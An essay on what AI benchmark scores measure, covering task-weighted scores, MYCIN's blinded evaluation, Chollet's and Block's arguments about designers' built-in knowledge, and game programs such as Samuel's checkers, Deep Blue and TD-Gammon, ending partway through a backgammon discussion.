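# What benchmark scores measure: task performance, built-in knowledge and the engineers' share

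## What does a score on a specified task tell us?

Evaluation in artificial intelligence (AI) means measuring how well AI systems perform, usually to compare them or to decide whether they are fit for use. It nearly always involves a specified task, such as translating sentences, winning a game or finding tumours in scans. Researchers run the system on examples of the task, grade the results and publish a number. That number measures performance on the task, but people often take a high score on a hard task as a sign that the system is intelligent or would do well at other things. Whether that inference is justified depends on what contributed to the score, including the evaluator's choice of tasks and, some researchers argue, the engineers' knowledge and effort.

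The habit of testing AI on tasks follows from Marvin Minsky's 1968 definition of the field as "the science of making machines capable of performing tasks that would require intelligence" if people did them. Under this definition a machine only has to do the task, so anyone can check the result by setting the task. John McCarthy, like Minsky a founder of the field, gave a more ambitious definition in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007): "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines". This requires the machine itself to be intelligent, and McCarthy admitted that nobody yet had a solid definition of intelligence that did not depend on comparison with humans.

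Hernández-Orallo (2016) points out in *AI Evaluation* that most AI research fits Minsky's definition better than McCarthy's, and the research has been evaluated accordingly. He calls the usual practice task-oriented evaluation, which means judging a system by its performance on a specified set of tasks. AI has a long record of success by that standard. Machines overtook people at calculation in the nineteenth century, at cryptography in the 1940s and at chess in the 1990s. The record is much less clear by McCarthy's standard. Chess programs reached grandmaster level by substituting huge amounts of computation for understanding, and McCarthy complained that competition and commerce had taken over what should have been a scientific domain. He said it was as if geneticists had "organized fruit fly races" and spent their efforts on breeding flies to win them.

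### From performance to a score

A task, in this kind of evaluation, is a piece of work that comes with a way of grading the result. The system is everything that produces the graded behaviour: the program or trained model, the software around it and its settings. Performance is how well the system does on one task. A score is the single number that the evaluator computes from the performances, and Hernández-Orallo gives the most common way of computing it:

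$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{t} p(t)\,\bar{r}(s, t)$$

Here $s$ is the system, and the sum runs over every task $t$ in the set. Because systems and measurements can vary by chance, $\bar{r}(s, t)$ is the system's expected performance on task $t$, roughly its average over many runs. The weight of each task is $p(t)$, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose an insurance office wants a program to sort its letters, read amounts off invoices and draft replies. Program A succeeds on 0.9 of the sorting, 0.6 of the invoices and 0.1 of the replies, while program B succeeds on 0.6 of each. Sorting makes up 0.5 of the office's jobs, invoices 0.3 and replies 0.2, and these shares are the weights in the score. Program A scores 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.65 and program B scores 0.60, so the office should buy A. At an office with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, A scores 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.05 = 0.41 and B still scores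 0.60.

Each program is the same in both offices. If invoices keep their weight of 0.3, the programs tie when sorting has a weight of about 0.44, so the winner depends on whether the evaluator gives sorting more or less weight than that.

These offices can weight each task by counting their mail, but a researcher who assembles a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems with a fixed way of scoring them) often has nothing comparable to count. A plain average still assigns weights, since each task counts for one third, and B then wins by 0.60 to 0.53. Units can also change how much each task counts without anyone noticing. If the first office grades replies out of 100 and leaves the other two tasks on a scale from 0 to 1, the totals become 2.63 for A and 12.48 for B, and the task with the smallest share of the mail decides the result. An evaluator may instead compare worst cases, where B wins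 by 0.6 to 0.1, or best cases, where A wins by 0.9 to 0.6. Hernández-Orallo warns that research teams can slip into best-case evaluation when they choose the problems for testing their own method.

Averaging over every possible problem does not avoid the choice of weights. The "no free lunch" theorems, a group of results in the theory of search and learning, show that if every problem is as probable as its opposite, any method that does better than another on some problems does worse on others, and all methods come out equal on average. Some people draw gloomy conclusions from this, but Hernández-Orallo replies that real problems do not occur with such probabilities. The reply seems right, but it means one system can beat another on average only because some problems count for more, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants a neutral score.

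An evaluator can read the code of a simple program and prove, for example, that it never loses at noughts and crosses. Most AI systems are too complicated for this, so evaluators measure performance by watching what the system does. Hernández-Orallo sorts their methods into three kinds: human judgement, problem sets and matches against opponents.

Judgement by people covers tests in which humans grade the system or serve as the comparison. The most famous is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. In 2014 organisers at the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene had passed because it convinced 33% of 30 judges that it was human. Hernández-Orallo thought the publicity preposterous, since earlier contests had produced much the same results. He considers the Turing test a test of resemblance to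 humans.

Problem sets are far more common. Machine-learning researchers, for instance, have long compared algorithms on datasets selected from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine. They usually run each algorithm ten times on each of 20 datasets. One run on each of 200 datasets would yield more information, but repeating runs is less work than preparing data.

In games such as chess or robot football, opponents take the place of tasks in the formula. A player's score then depends on how strong the opponents are, so comparing scores from two tournaments requires a rating method such as Elo and some players who took part in both.

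### MYCIN's prescriptions

One of the better early uses of task-oriented evaluation relied on human judges. It tested MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University began in the 1970s to advise doctors on which antibiotics to give for serious infections. MYCIN was an expert system, with a store of if-then rules and a separate mechanism for chaining them. The mechanism worked backward from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It looked for rules that would establish the goal and asked the doctor for the facts those rules required.

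*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes how people supplied MYCIN's rules. Two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, stated rules at meetings, and Edward Shortliffe, a medical student who was also studying computer science, quickly turned them into a working prototype so that the physicians could see the consequences. The rules are a clear example of built-in knowledge, which is knowledge about a task that people put into a system by design. This way of working also fits Rapaport's gloss on Minsky's definition of AI in *Two Contrasting Definitions of AI* (2003): "Using humans to tell us how to program computers."

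An early evaluation of MYCIN's advice on bloodstream infections gave encouraging results that were hard to interpret, because the judges knew which advice was MYCIN's and disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, therefore ran a blinded study of meningitis, an infection around the brain that doctors must often treat before they know its cause. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult past cases from a county hospital, including at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial case. The team summarised each case up to the point of treatment and ran MYCIN on the summaries without modifying the program.

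Five Stanford faculty specialists, a postdoctoral fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries, with any reference books they liked and no time limit. The treatment the patient had actually received was the tenth prescription for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on the management of meningitis, read the prescriptions in random order and a standard format. They did not know who the prescribers were, or that one of them was a computer program. For each case, they wrote their own recommendation and then rated every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. That gave 80 ratings per prescriber.

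| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
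| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The faculty averaged 55.5%, about ten points below MYCIN. Ratings differed significantly among the ten prescribers (p < 0.01), but MYCIN led the best faculty member by two ratings out of 80. A cautious reading is that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the specialists.

The judges disagreed so much that MYCIN's 65% is better than it looks. In one case, MYCIN and four of the judges recommended penicillin alone, while the other four judges wanted a second drug as well and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. The last column of the table avoids this problem by showing only whether the drugs would have worked against the organism that doctors eventually identified. But this measure rewards prescribing everything. The county hospital's doctors never missed an organism either, but in six of the ten cases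 they gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases is a small sample. In the terms of the formula, the study also put nearly all the weight on difficult meningitis cases, so 65% does not estimate how often specialists would have accepted MYCIN's advice on an ordinary ward. The judges would probably have agreed with one another more often if the cases had been more routine.

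I would still call this a fair use of the method, because the claim matches the test. Yu and colleagues say openly that the program's knowledge came from specialists' experience, published case series and hundreds of records from three hospitals, and they give this as a reason for the strong result. The program was meant for physicians with little experience of the disease, who needed correct advice and did not need to know whether the program was intelligent.

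The physician also supplied knowledge that MYCIN lacked. McCarthy (1996) gave the example of a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, for whom MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. This would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before then. A doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms and treatments but had no notion of a patient, of death or of events in time. So a score from ten cases of meningitis doesn't show how well MYCIN would handle cholera, and it is valid only if a competent person reads the advice.

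Researchers still use blinded panels for this purpose. *Comparison of OneChoice AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Recommendations with Infectious Disease Specialists*, a study of treatment for urinary tract infections in Lima, found that physicians agreed with the software's first recommendation about half the time. Where they disagreed, an outside panel preferred the software's choice in most cases, without knowing which choice was the software's. The study does not conclude that the software is clinically superior overall, because the panel's preference applies only to the cases of disagreement.

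### Tasks and abilities

A score on a specified task is enough for a buyer of mail-sorting software, but not for someone who wants to know what else the system could do or how far AI as a field has come. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, Hernández-Orallo calls evaluating AI by tasks "short-sighted". Computers surpassed the best human chess players in the late 1990s, but Go, a board game that looks similar, took about 20 more years and a completely different approach.

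Hernández-Orallo's alternative is ability-oriented evaluation, which judges a system by general abilities inferred from many tasks, including tasks it was not prepared for. An ability is a property that lets a person or system perform well across a range of tasks. Spatial ability, for example, is necessary but not sufficient for driving a car. Abilities allow someone to acquire skills, such as programming in Python. Psychologists routinely assess people this way, with batteries of tests.

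Inferring an ability from task scores is harder than averaging them, because nobody observes an ability directly. A system may fail a task for reasons unrelated to the ability, such as an input format it cannot handle, or succeed without having the ability. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) ask that a system succeed reliably, and not by coincidence, under varied conditions and on several tasks before anyone credits it with an ability. They would record the results as a profile rather than a single number.

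Hernández-Orallo recommends task-oriented evaluation for specialised systems and ability-oriented evaluation for general ones. Meertens and colleagues find this division appealing but too simple. Many specialised systems work in changing surroundings, among other agents and with uncertain information. A delivery robot has one job, but doing it on a busy street takes more general abilities, and a test of isolated deliveries would reveal little about what happens when something goes wrong. Meertens and colleagues accept that some environments are constrained enough for task performance to suffice, but they object to assuming this by default whenever a system is specialised.

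I think the objection is correct. MYCIN was as specialised as any system, and it still gave dangerous advice just outside its tested range. Whether task performance is enough depends less on the kind of system than on the decision and the conditions of use. It is enough when the decision concerns that task, the test cases resemble the real ones in kind and proportion, and somebody can catch cases outside the tested range. Much of engineering and medicine meets these conditions, at least for a while, and there it makes no difference to the user how the system gets its answers or who supplied the knowledge.

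Whether its makers prepared a machine for a task matters a great deal to a claim about the machine itself. Hernández-Orallo suggests restating McCarthy's aim without the word "intelligence", as building machines that can handle tasks that are new to them and that nobody has prepared them for. MYCIN's 65% is not evidence of that ability, because its makers had prepared it for exactly the task on which the judges rated it.

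## Why would a score belong to the engineers as well as the system?

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hernández-Orallo remarks that it was really the research team that beat him, with the help of a powerful computer. He thinks it fair to say that tests of specialised AI systems evaluate the researchers more than the systems, because the researchers usually put so much programming and task knowledge into them. He then sets aside the question of whom to praise. His remark can also be read as a point about evidence, and the argument for that reading is stronger.

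Deep Blue won by searching through possible moves, and people had written the search and supplied the chess knowledge. Hardly anyone disputes that the win therefore depended on the designers' work as well as on the system, just as MYCIN's 65% depended on rules that came from physicians.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) makes the more contentious claim that intelligence lies in the process of acquiring a skill, and that the skill itself is the output of that process. Suppose an engineer works out how to solve one type of IQ-test question and writes the solution as a program. The program can answer only questions of that type, while the engineer could work out solutions to a vast range of other problems. Chollet thinks the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

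Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it and can presumably learn many other things. A chess program may have learned nothing, because its designers can work out how to play and build that into the program. Strong play is therefore weaker evidence of a general ability to learn in a program than in a person.

Probability makes the difference more exact. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that a player, human or machine, can learn a wide range of new tasks, and let $E$ be the observation that it plays chess at grandmaster level. The strength of $E$ as evidence for $G$ is the ratio

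$$\frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid \text{not } G)}$$

For people, the top of this fraction is small, since few good learners become grandmasters. But the bottom is almost zero, because a person who could not learn could not become one, so the ratio is very large. For programs, the designers provide another way to reach that level. If they can make a program play this well whether or not it can learn anything else, the top and bottom are about equal, the ratio is near 1, and the program's chess is almost no evidence about $G$.

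Many researchers in the 1970s expected the ratio to be large for programs too. Allen Newell, a psychologist and computer science pioneer, wrote in 1973 that chess was known to involve reasoning, search, perception, memory, planning and several kinds of learning. It seemed that a program would need all of these to beat a champion. Chollet replies that humans use these abilities to play chess, but a machine can take shortcuts. General abilities are enough to learn chess, but a chess program offers no clear path to general abilities. After Deep Blue's victory, researchers knew how to build a chess champion but had learned little about human thought.

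### Situations that are new to the developer

The obvious safeguard against a designer supplying the answers is to test the system on examples it has not seen. Generalization, informally, is the ability to handle situations that differ from those encountered before. Chollet points out that this definition does not specify who encountered the earlier situations, and he distinguishes two kinds of generalization.

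System-centric generalization is the ability of a learning system to handle situations that the system itself has not encountered. If an engineer trains an image classifier on $N$ pictures, its errors on other pictures measure this ability. The usual statistics of machine learning measure generalization this way, and they do not account for any knowledge that the developer built in.

Developer-aware generalization is a system's ability to handle situations that neither it nor its developer has encountered before. The term also applies to systems that don't learn. In Chollet's example, an engineer looks at $N$ pictures and writes fixed rules for classifying them. The program's errors on other pictures measure its developer-aware generalization.

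Suppose an engineer studies 100 photographs of cats and dogs, and the finished program classifies 96 of them correctly. It also classifies 70 correctly out of another 100 that the engineer never saw. Under the system-centric standard, all 200 photographs count, because the program has had no training and they are all new to it. It therefore scores 166 out of 200, or 83%. Under the developer-aware standard, only the 100 photographs that the engineer never saw count, so the program scores 70%.

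Chollet notes that the two standards become the same if the developer counts as part of the system. The engineer and the program together have seen only the first hundred photographs. The 70% therefore measures how well the pair generalizes, and in this fairly precise sense the score belongs to the engineers as well.

Every rule in the program came from the engineer, who used 100 photographs to form a view of how cats differ from dogs, so the score does not show how well the program would do by itself. Testing on other photographs removes the benefit of fitting rules to those 100, but the score still reflects what the engineer knows about cats. To learn something about the program alone, an evaluator needs situations that the engineer's preparation doesn't help with. Chollet uses "broad generalization" to mean the ability to handle such situations across a broad category of tasks without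 further human intervention. At the bottom of his scale, a program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possibility does not generalize at all, because no position can be new to it or its author.

Designers can also raise a system's score by supplying practice. Chollet imagines a table that stores past situations, each with a suitable action. For a new situation, it uses the action from the most similar stored one. With dense enough examples, the table could master any video game. It counts as a learning system, but its ability to generalize depends only on its rule for judging similarity, so more data doesn't improve that ability. A system that learns from data may therefore still lack the ability a human would need for the same score.

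### Block's stored-answer machine

The philosopher Ned Block described a simpler table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to refute the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is just the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. His example is an hour-long Turing test.

Only finitely many strings of sentences can fit into an hour of typing. Block imagines programmers who list all the strings that read as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might use the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a string that begins with it and types that string's second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine picks a string that begins with all three sentences and types its fourth, and so on for an hour.

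Block imagines a machine that takes its replies from a list its programmers wrote. If they have done their job, every reply is sensible. Block still concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence it exhibits is the programmers'. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it in the list.

Block argues that if people build a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it exhibits is its own, just as a child's intelligence is the child's own after years of effort by the parents. So his argument does not rely on the principle that a machine's intelligence belongs to its designers just because they designed it. It matters whether the designers supplied the answers or something that can find answers. Without this distinction, a designed machine could never show intelligence,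 however it performed.

The argument also applies to people. Block describes a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once, playing black against one and white against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so they are really playing each other. He must either win one game and lose the other or draw both, a very good result against grandmasters. Anyone who saw only the games would think Jones was a brilliant player, but would change their mind on learning that he used a method he had read about in a comic book.

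Nobody could build the stored-answer machine. Block works with an old estimate of $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes arbitrarily that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. With 100 sentences in an hour, the number of strings is

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that a definition of intelligence fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. The reply is adequate for refuting a definition, but an evaluator has to deal only with machines that can exist. If a test has vastly more possible questions than anyone could have prepared for, a good score does rule out a pure list of answers.

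It does not rule out a shorter list with some tricks added. Block suggests this combination for anyone who only wants to do as well as most people, who misread questions and get bored. The tricks could be like those Joseph Weizenbaum used in the 1960s for a program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions about them.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply in a philosophy journal, disputes Block's diagnosis. It agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If the reply is correct, behaviour alone could in principle show that the machine lacks intelligence. That would help evaluators, who often can observe only behaviour.

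In a footnote, Block considers an identical machine that came about by cosmic accident, with no programmers, and concludes that it would be just as unintelligent because its processing is so simple. Nobody else deserves the credit for this machine's replies, yet an hour of sensible conversation still doesn't show that it is intelligent. Designers matter to the argument because they are usually why a very simple mechanism performs well.

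### Lovelace's objection

In an 1842 memoir on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer planned by Charles Babbage, Ada Lovelace wrote that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If this were true of all computers, a score could only show what a machine's designers had known how to order it to do.

Turing (1950) gave several replies to Lovelace, of uneven quality. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had evidence only about the machines of her time, and that their failure to originate anything did not show that no machine could. He also asked who could be certain that their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

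Turing then considered the complaint that machines never surprise us. He said they often surprised him, mainly because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He expected critics to answer that such surprises came from his own mind and "reflect no credit on the machine". He replied that being surprised takes just as much of a creative mental act when the cause is a person or a book. He thought the complaint rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

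The point about the fallacy is important, but surprise is weak evidence that a machine has contributed anything. In the same paper, Turing describes a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, which answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones. But Turing chose the program himself, which shows that a designer can build in unpredictable behaviour like any other.

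Turing's best reply to Lovelace's objection concerns learning. He estimated that it would take about sixty people fifty years to write by hand a program that could hold its own in the imitation game, his name for the Turing test. He suggested instead writing a much simpler program, like a child's mind, and teaching it. The teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". This seriously weakens the objection, because people cannot have ordered in detail what they do not know about. But the teacher may still have supplied a great deal by designing the child machine and choosing its lessons.

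### Samuel's checkers program

In 1959, Arthur Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn to play checkers (draughts) better than the person who had written its program. It needed only 8 or 10 hours of playing time on the machine.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) used IBM's learning checkers programs to argue against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. The programs could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours, and their opponents said the programs showed originality in their tactics and in how they weighted different aspects of strategy. Wiener concluded that machines can transcend some of their designers' limitations, and that this could make them dangerous.

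*Science* published Wiener's article in May and a reply by Samuel in September. Samuel's own checkers program had beaten him, yet he sided with the popular belief. In the central passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules that the programmer specified.

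The two men were emphasising different parts of the same kind of program. Samuel's program looked several moves ahead and gave each position it reached a value:

$$\text{value} = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + w_3 f_3 + \dots$$

Each $f$ is a feature of the position, such as the advantage in pieces, and each $w$ is its weight. In the learning experiments that adjusted the weights, people listed features that seemed relevant, and the program had to learn how much each one mattered. Samuel also fixed the sign of the term for pieces, so that having more of them was good. With the sign reversed, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. None of his attempts to evaluate positions without the usual checkers concepts had succeeded. However, he chose not to improve the program's play by giving it standard openings or other human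 knowledge of playing technique.

People supplied the goal and the features, as Samuel insisted, but they could not have supplied the weights, because nobody knew them. A program that used those weights could beat its author. The claim that nothing comes out that was not put in is true here only if "put in" covers everything that follows from the rules, known or unknown, which is very close to the fallacy Turing had described. A system can therefore score higher than its designers could, even at a task they prepared it for.

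Samuel's checkers program was still a long way from general ability. Samuel contrasted two approaches to machine learning, one that might lead to general-purpose learners and one that builds a network to learn "only certain specific things". He chose the second, which meant that people would have to reprogram the machine for each new application. His program acquired part of its skill by learning, but within a framework that a person had built for checkers.

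The program's skill was also fairly modest. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM called one of the nation's foremost players. Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote a much stronger checkers program, points out that Nealey had not yet won even a state title and that both sides blundered (his account is reproduced in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*). Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight.

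Samuel never changed his mind. In comments on Wiener's work for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later attitude to automation as "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers". He preferred a 1952 paper in which Wiener had argued that the machine's dangers are merely those of human stupidity in material form. Much of their disagreement was thus about control and blame. Somebody could agree with Samuel on both and still accept that the program discovered its weights itself.

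### Knowledge from evolution and teachers

Humans do not start from nothing either. Evolution shaped their brains, and a grandmaster has usually learned from coaches and books on openings. If outside knowledge disqualifies a program, it might seem to disqualify humans too.

Chollet accepts that people are born with priors, meaning whatever a learner has before it encounters a task or trains for it. These include reflexes, ways of learning, and expectations about objects, other agents, small numbers and space. He regards them as the source of human learning ability, since no learner can learn from data without assumptions about it. But evolution can pass on only what matters for survival and reproduction and stays stable over very long periods, which excludes knowledge of chess. Inherited knowledge is therefore much more general than what engineers can write into a program for one game.

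Teaching is a harder case because a pupil needs ability to turn lessons into skill, so a well-taught player's results still show something about the player. But a pupil who merely memorises answers is much like the stored-answer machine. Block mentions someone who understands only English and has memorised a set of replies in Chinese. Even if the replies are excellent, they are not evidence that this person understands Chinese.

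The objection therefore changes the argument but doesn't refute it. We assume by default that people acquire their skills themselves, but that assumption can fail, and the more outside help someone has had, the weaker the evidence from their score. If a student scores 90% after a year of coaching on one type of puzzle, that is weaker evidence of aptitude than the same score from a student seeing the puzzles for the first time. Designers of intelligence tests already assume that people do not practise for them. Chollet asks for the same care with machines, and proposes comparing systems that start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice. By his definition, the more intelligent system is the one that ends up with more skill, and he also turns this idea into a formal measure.

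### Results and goalposts

Users have a reason to care about the engineers' share when conditions are likely to change. If a program's success depended on engineers who studied the situation and wrote rules for it, somebody will have to study the new situation too, so a buyer should ask whether the engineers will be available to do that. Chollet accepts that someone who wants exactly one task done can reasonably care only about results.

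A more hostile reply is that critics change the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics said that this was not thinking. People in the field call this the "AI effect". Another writer, Reed, complained that a machine's feat stops counting as intelligent once we know how the machine does it, and added, "If I beat the world's chess champion, I'd be regarded as highly bright."

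Chollet answers that Reed would deserve a reputation for intelligence and a chess program would not, because we would know that Reed had to learn chess, which took a general ability to learn. Chollet thinks that people who complain of the AI effect confuse the intelligence of the researchers who create a program with that of the program. He concludes that skill at one task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range of tasks.

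This is a good answer for Deep Blue, but it doesn't completely clear the critics. Many people did expect chess to require the whole range of rational thought, and they were right to drop the idea when a machine won without it. But every system has designers, so a critic could credit them after any result, and then no result could count in a machine's favour. Hernández-Orallo, who describes the AI effect himself, thinks it would be unfair to deny that some systems show some intelligent behaviour, especially those that can learn.

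We can avoid this by saying beforehand what would count. Chollet does so by asking for tasks that neither the system nor its developers know in advance. Open problems in mathematics partly meet this condition, because developers cannot have stored an answer that nobody knew. The developers may still have supplied the method, so a critic would have to look at how the program found the solution.

### Praise and evidence

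Saying that a score belongs to the engineers can mean that they deserve the praise, or that the score is poor evidence of what the system could do elsewhere.

The claim about praise is of little use in evaluation. Engineers who built a truly intelligent machine would deserve great praise, and the machine would still be intelligent. Having no engineers doesn't make a machine more intelligent either, as Block's cosmic accident shows. Samuel chose the features his program used but not their weights. The program beat him, and no obvious rule divides the credit for those wins.

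Despite these objections, it remains true that a high score is evidence of a system's general ability only to the extent that its designers could not have produced the score another way, by supplying knowledge or practice for that task. Supplying either one raises the denominator of the ratio above. An evaluator can lower it by testing the system on tasks that nobody could have prepared for, or by finding out what the designers supplied and how well the system does without it.

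When the ratio is 1, the score does not show whether the system has general ability. The result is still real. Deep Blue did beat Kasparov, and it is hard to believe that anyone on its team could have beaten him themselves. Saying that the team won is an exaggeration, but a useful one if it stops people from concluding that Deep Blue could think about anything other than chess. Anyone who claims that the engineers explain a particular score has to show what the engineers contributed and how much difference it made.

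## How much human knowledge was in the programs that won at games?

Engineers' contribution to a score is easiest to show in game-playing programs, because several teams published detailed accounts of the knowledge they built in. Some designers also tested a version with less of that knowledge, which gives some evidence of how much it contributed. The programs date from 1991 to 2019 and no longer indicate what AI can or cannot do.

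People can put knowledge about a game into a program in several ways:

- They write rules for choosing moves, or features of a position for the program to weigh, as Samuel did for checkers.
- They choose the form of the input, such as a grid of stones instead of a camera image.
- They program a search procedure that looks ahead through possible moves.
- They shape the reward, which means giving the program credit during training for steps that they believe lead to a win.
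- They simplify the task by removing some of its rules or options.
- They hand part of the task to a separate solver, a conventional program that computes the answer to that part.

### Deep Blue

*Deep Blue* (2002) describes the chess machine that Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu built at IBM. The machine's 480 special-purpose chips examined more than 100 million positions per second. They scored each position by checking for about 8,000 features, such as a rook on an open file or a king with poor shelter. The team chose these features and set most of their weights by hand, with some automatic tuning. Samuel had let his checkers program set its own weights almost 40 years earlier.

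Deep Blue began each game from a book of about 4,000 opening positions, which the grandmaster Joel Benjamin compiled with help from three other grandmasters. Outside the book, statistics from 700,000 grandmaster games could influence its choice of move. For the endgame, it had databases with the exact result of every position with five or fewer pieces, and of some with six. Computers had worked these results out backward from the final positions, so they contained no grandmaster's judgement. The databases still count as built-in knowledge because people gave them to the machine before the match.

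Deep Blue's engineers also kept working on it after seeing it play. Kasparov beat an earlier version 4–2 in 1996. Before the 1997 rematch, the engineers more than doubled the number of chips and enlarged the set of features, and the match rules let them change the program between games. Deep Blue won 3½–2½.

Very little of this result came from learning, but a good deal came from computation, since nobody told the machine what to play in middlegame positions that had never come up before.

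### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, tried to build much less human knowledge into his backgammon program. In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their pieces around a board in opposite directions. A piece standing alone is a "blot", and an opponent who lands on it sends it back to the start. Two or more pieces on the same point are safe, and the opponent can't land there.

Tesauro, in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, trained neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The network received a position and estimated White's probability of winning. The program listed the legal moves for each roll and played the one with the best estimate for the side to move. It played both sides, starting from random weights, and changed the weights after every move:

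$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the set of weights at move $t$, and $Y_t$ is the estimate at that move. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ shows how a small change in each weight would affect the estimate at move $k$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly it shrinks for earlier positions. Suppose the estimate drops from 0.60 to 0.50 after a move. The difference is −0.10, so the formula lowers the estimate for the earlier position. With Tesauro's $\lambda$ of 0.7, it applies 0.7 of that correction to the position before, 0.49 to the one before that, and so on. At the end of the game, the actual result (1 or 0) replaces the next estimate.

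Tesauro tested the networks against Gammontool, a commercial program that beginners beat about 40% of the time, decent intermediate players 60% and experts 75%. He also compared them with Neurogammon, his earlier program, which won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

| Program | Source of skill | Hand-made features | Wins against Gammontool | Wins against Neurogammon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network before training | None | No | about 1% | – |
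| Expert-trained network | Expert examples | No | 59.4% | – |
| Neurogammon | Expert examples | Yes | 65% | – |
| Self-trained network | Its own games | No | 66.2% | 50% |
| Self-trained network with features | Its own games | Yes | 73% | nearly 60% |

The self-trained network's win rate against Gammontool rose from 1% to 66.2% without features, and it beat the network trained on more than 15,000 expert positions by 55% to 45% over 10,000 games. Hand-made features, such as the strength of a blockade, appear to have added about seven points against Gammontool. But the network with features also had twice as many hidden units (the internal nodes between input and output) and trained on at least 300,000 games instead of 200,000. Tesauro had found that both changes improved play, so the features probably account for only part of the gain.

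Tesauro called the version without features "knowledge-free", which is nearly right, although he still chose the form of the input. In the longer journal version, Tesauro (1992) explains that four inputs described each player's pieces at each location. Three of them marked one, two and three pieces separately, and the fourth counted any beyond three. The network therefore had separate inputs for a blot (a single piece) and a pair. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) reports that the networks first learned simple ideas such as "blots are bad", which they could express by adding up weighted inputs. The encoding must have made these ideas easier to find, though it did not specify whether blots were good or bad.

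Tesauro kept Neurogammon's features in the versions he named TD-Gammon. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games to three top players. Later versions had more training and a short search, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. Tesauro also added a formula from the 1970s for deciding when to double the stakes, which the network had not been trained to do.

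The best evidence that TD-Gammon learned is that it rated some opening moves differently from the experts, so nobody could have built in that preference. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by exposing a piece on a valuable point in the hope of securing it next turn. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two rearmost pieces higher. A few leading players tried this and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 the old play had almost disappeared.

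### The game's own contribution

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, suspected that Tesauro's program owed part of its success to the nature of backgammon. They used almost the same network as one of Tesauro's, with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, but replaced his learning formula with hill-climbing, which makes small random changes to the weights and keeps those that help.

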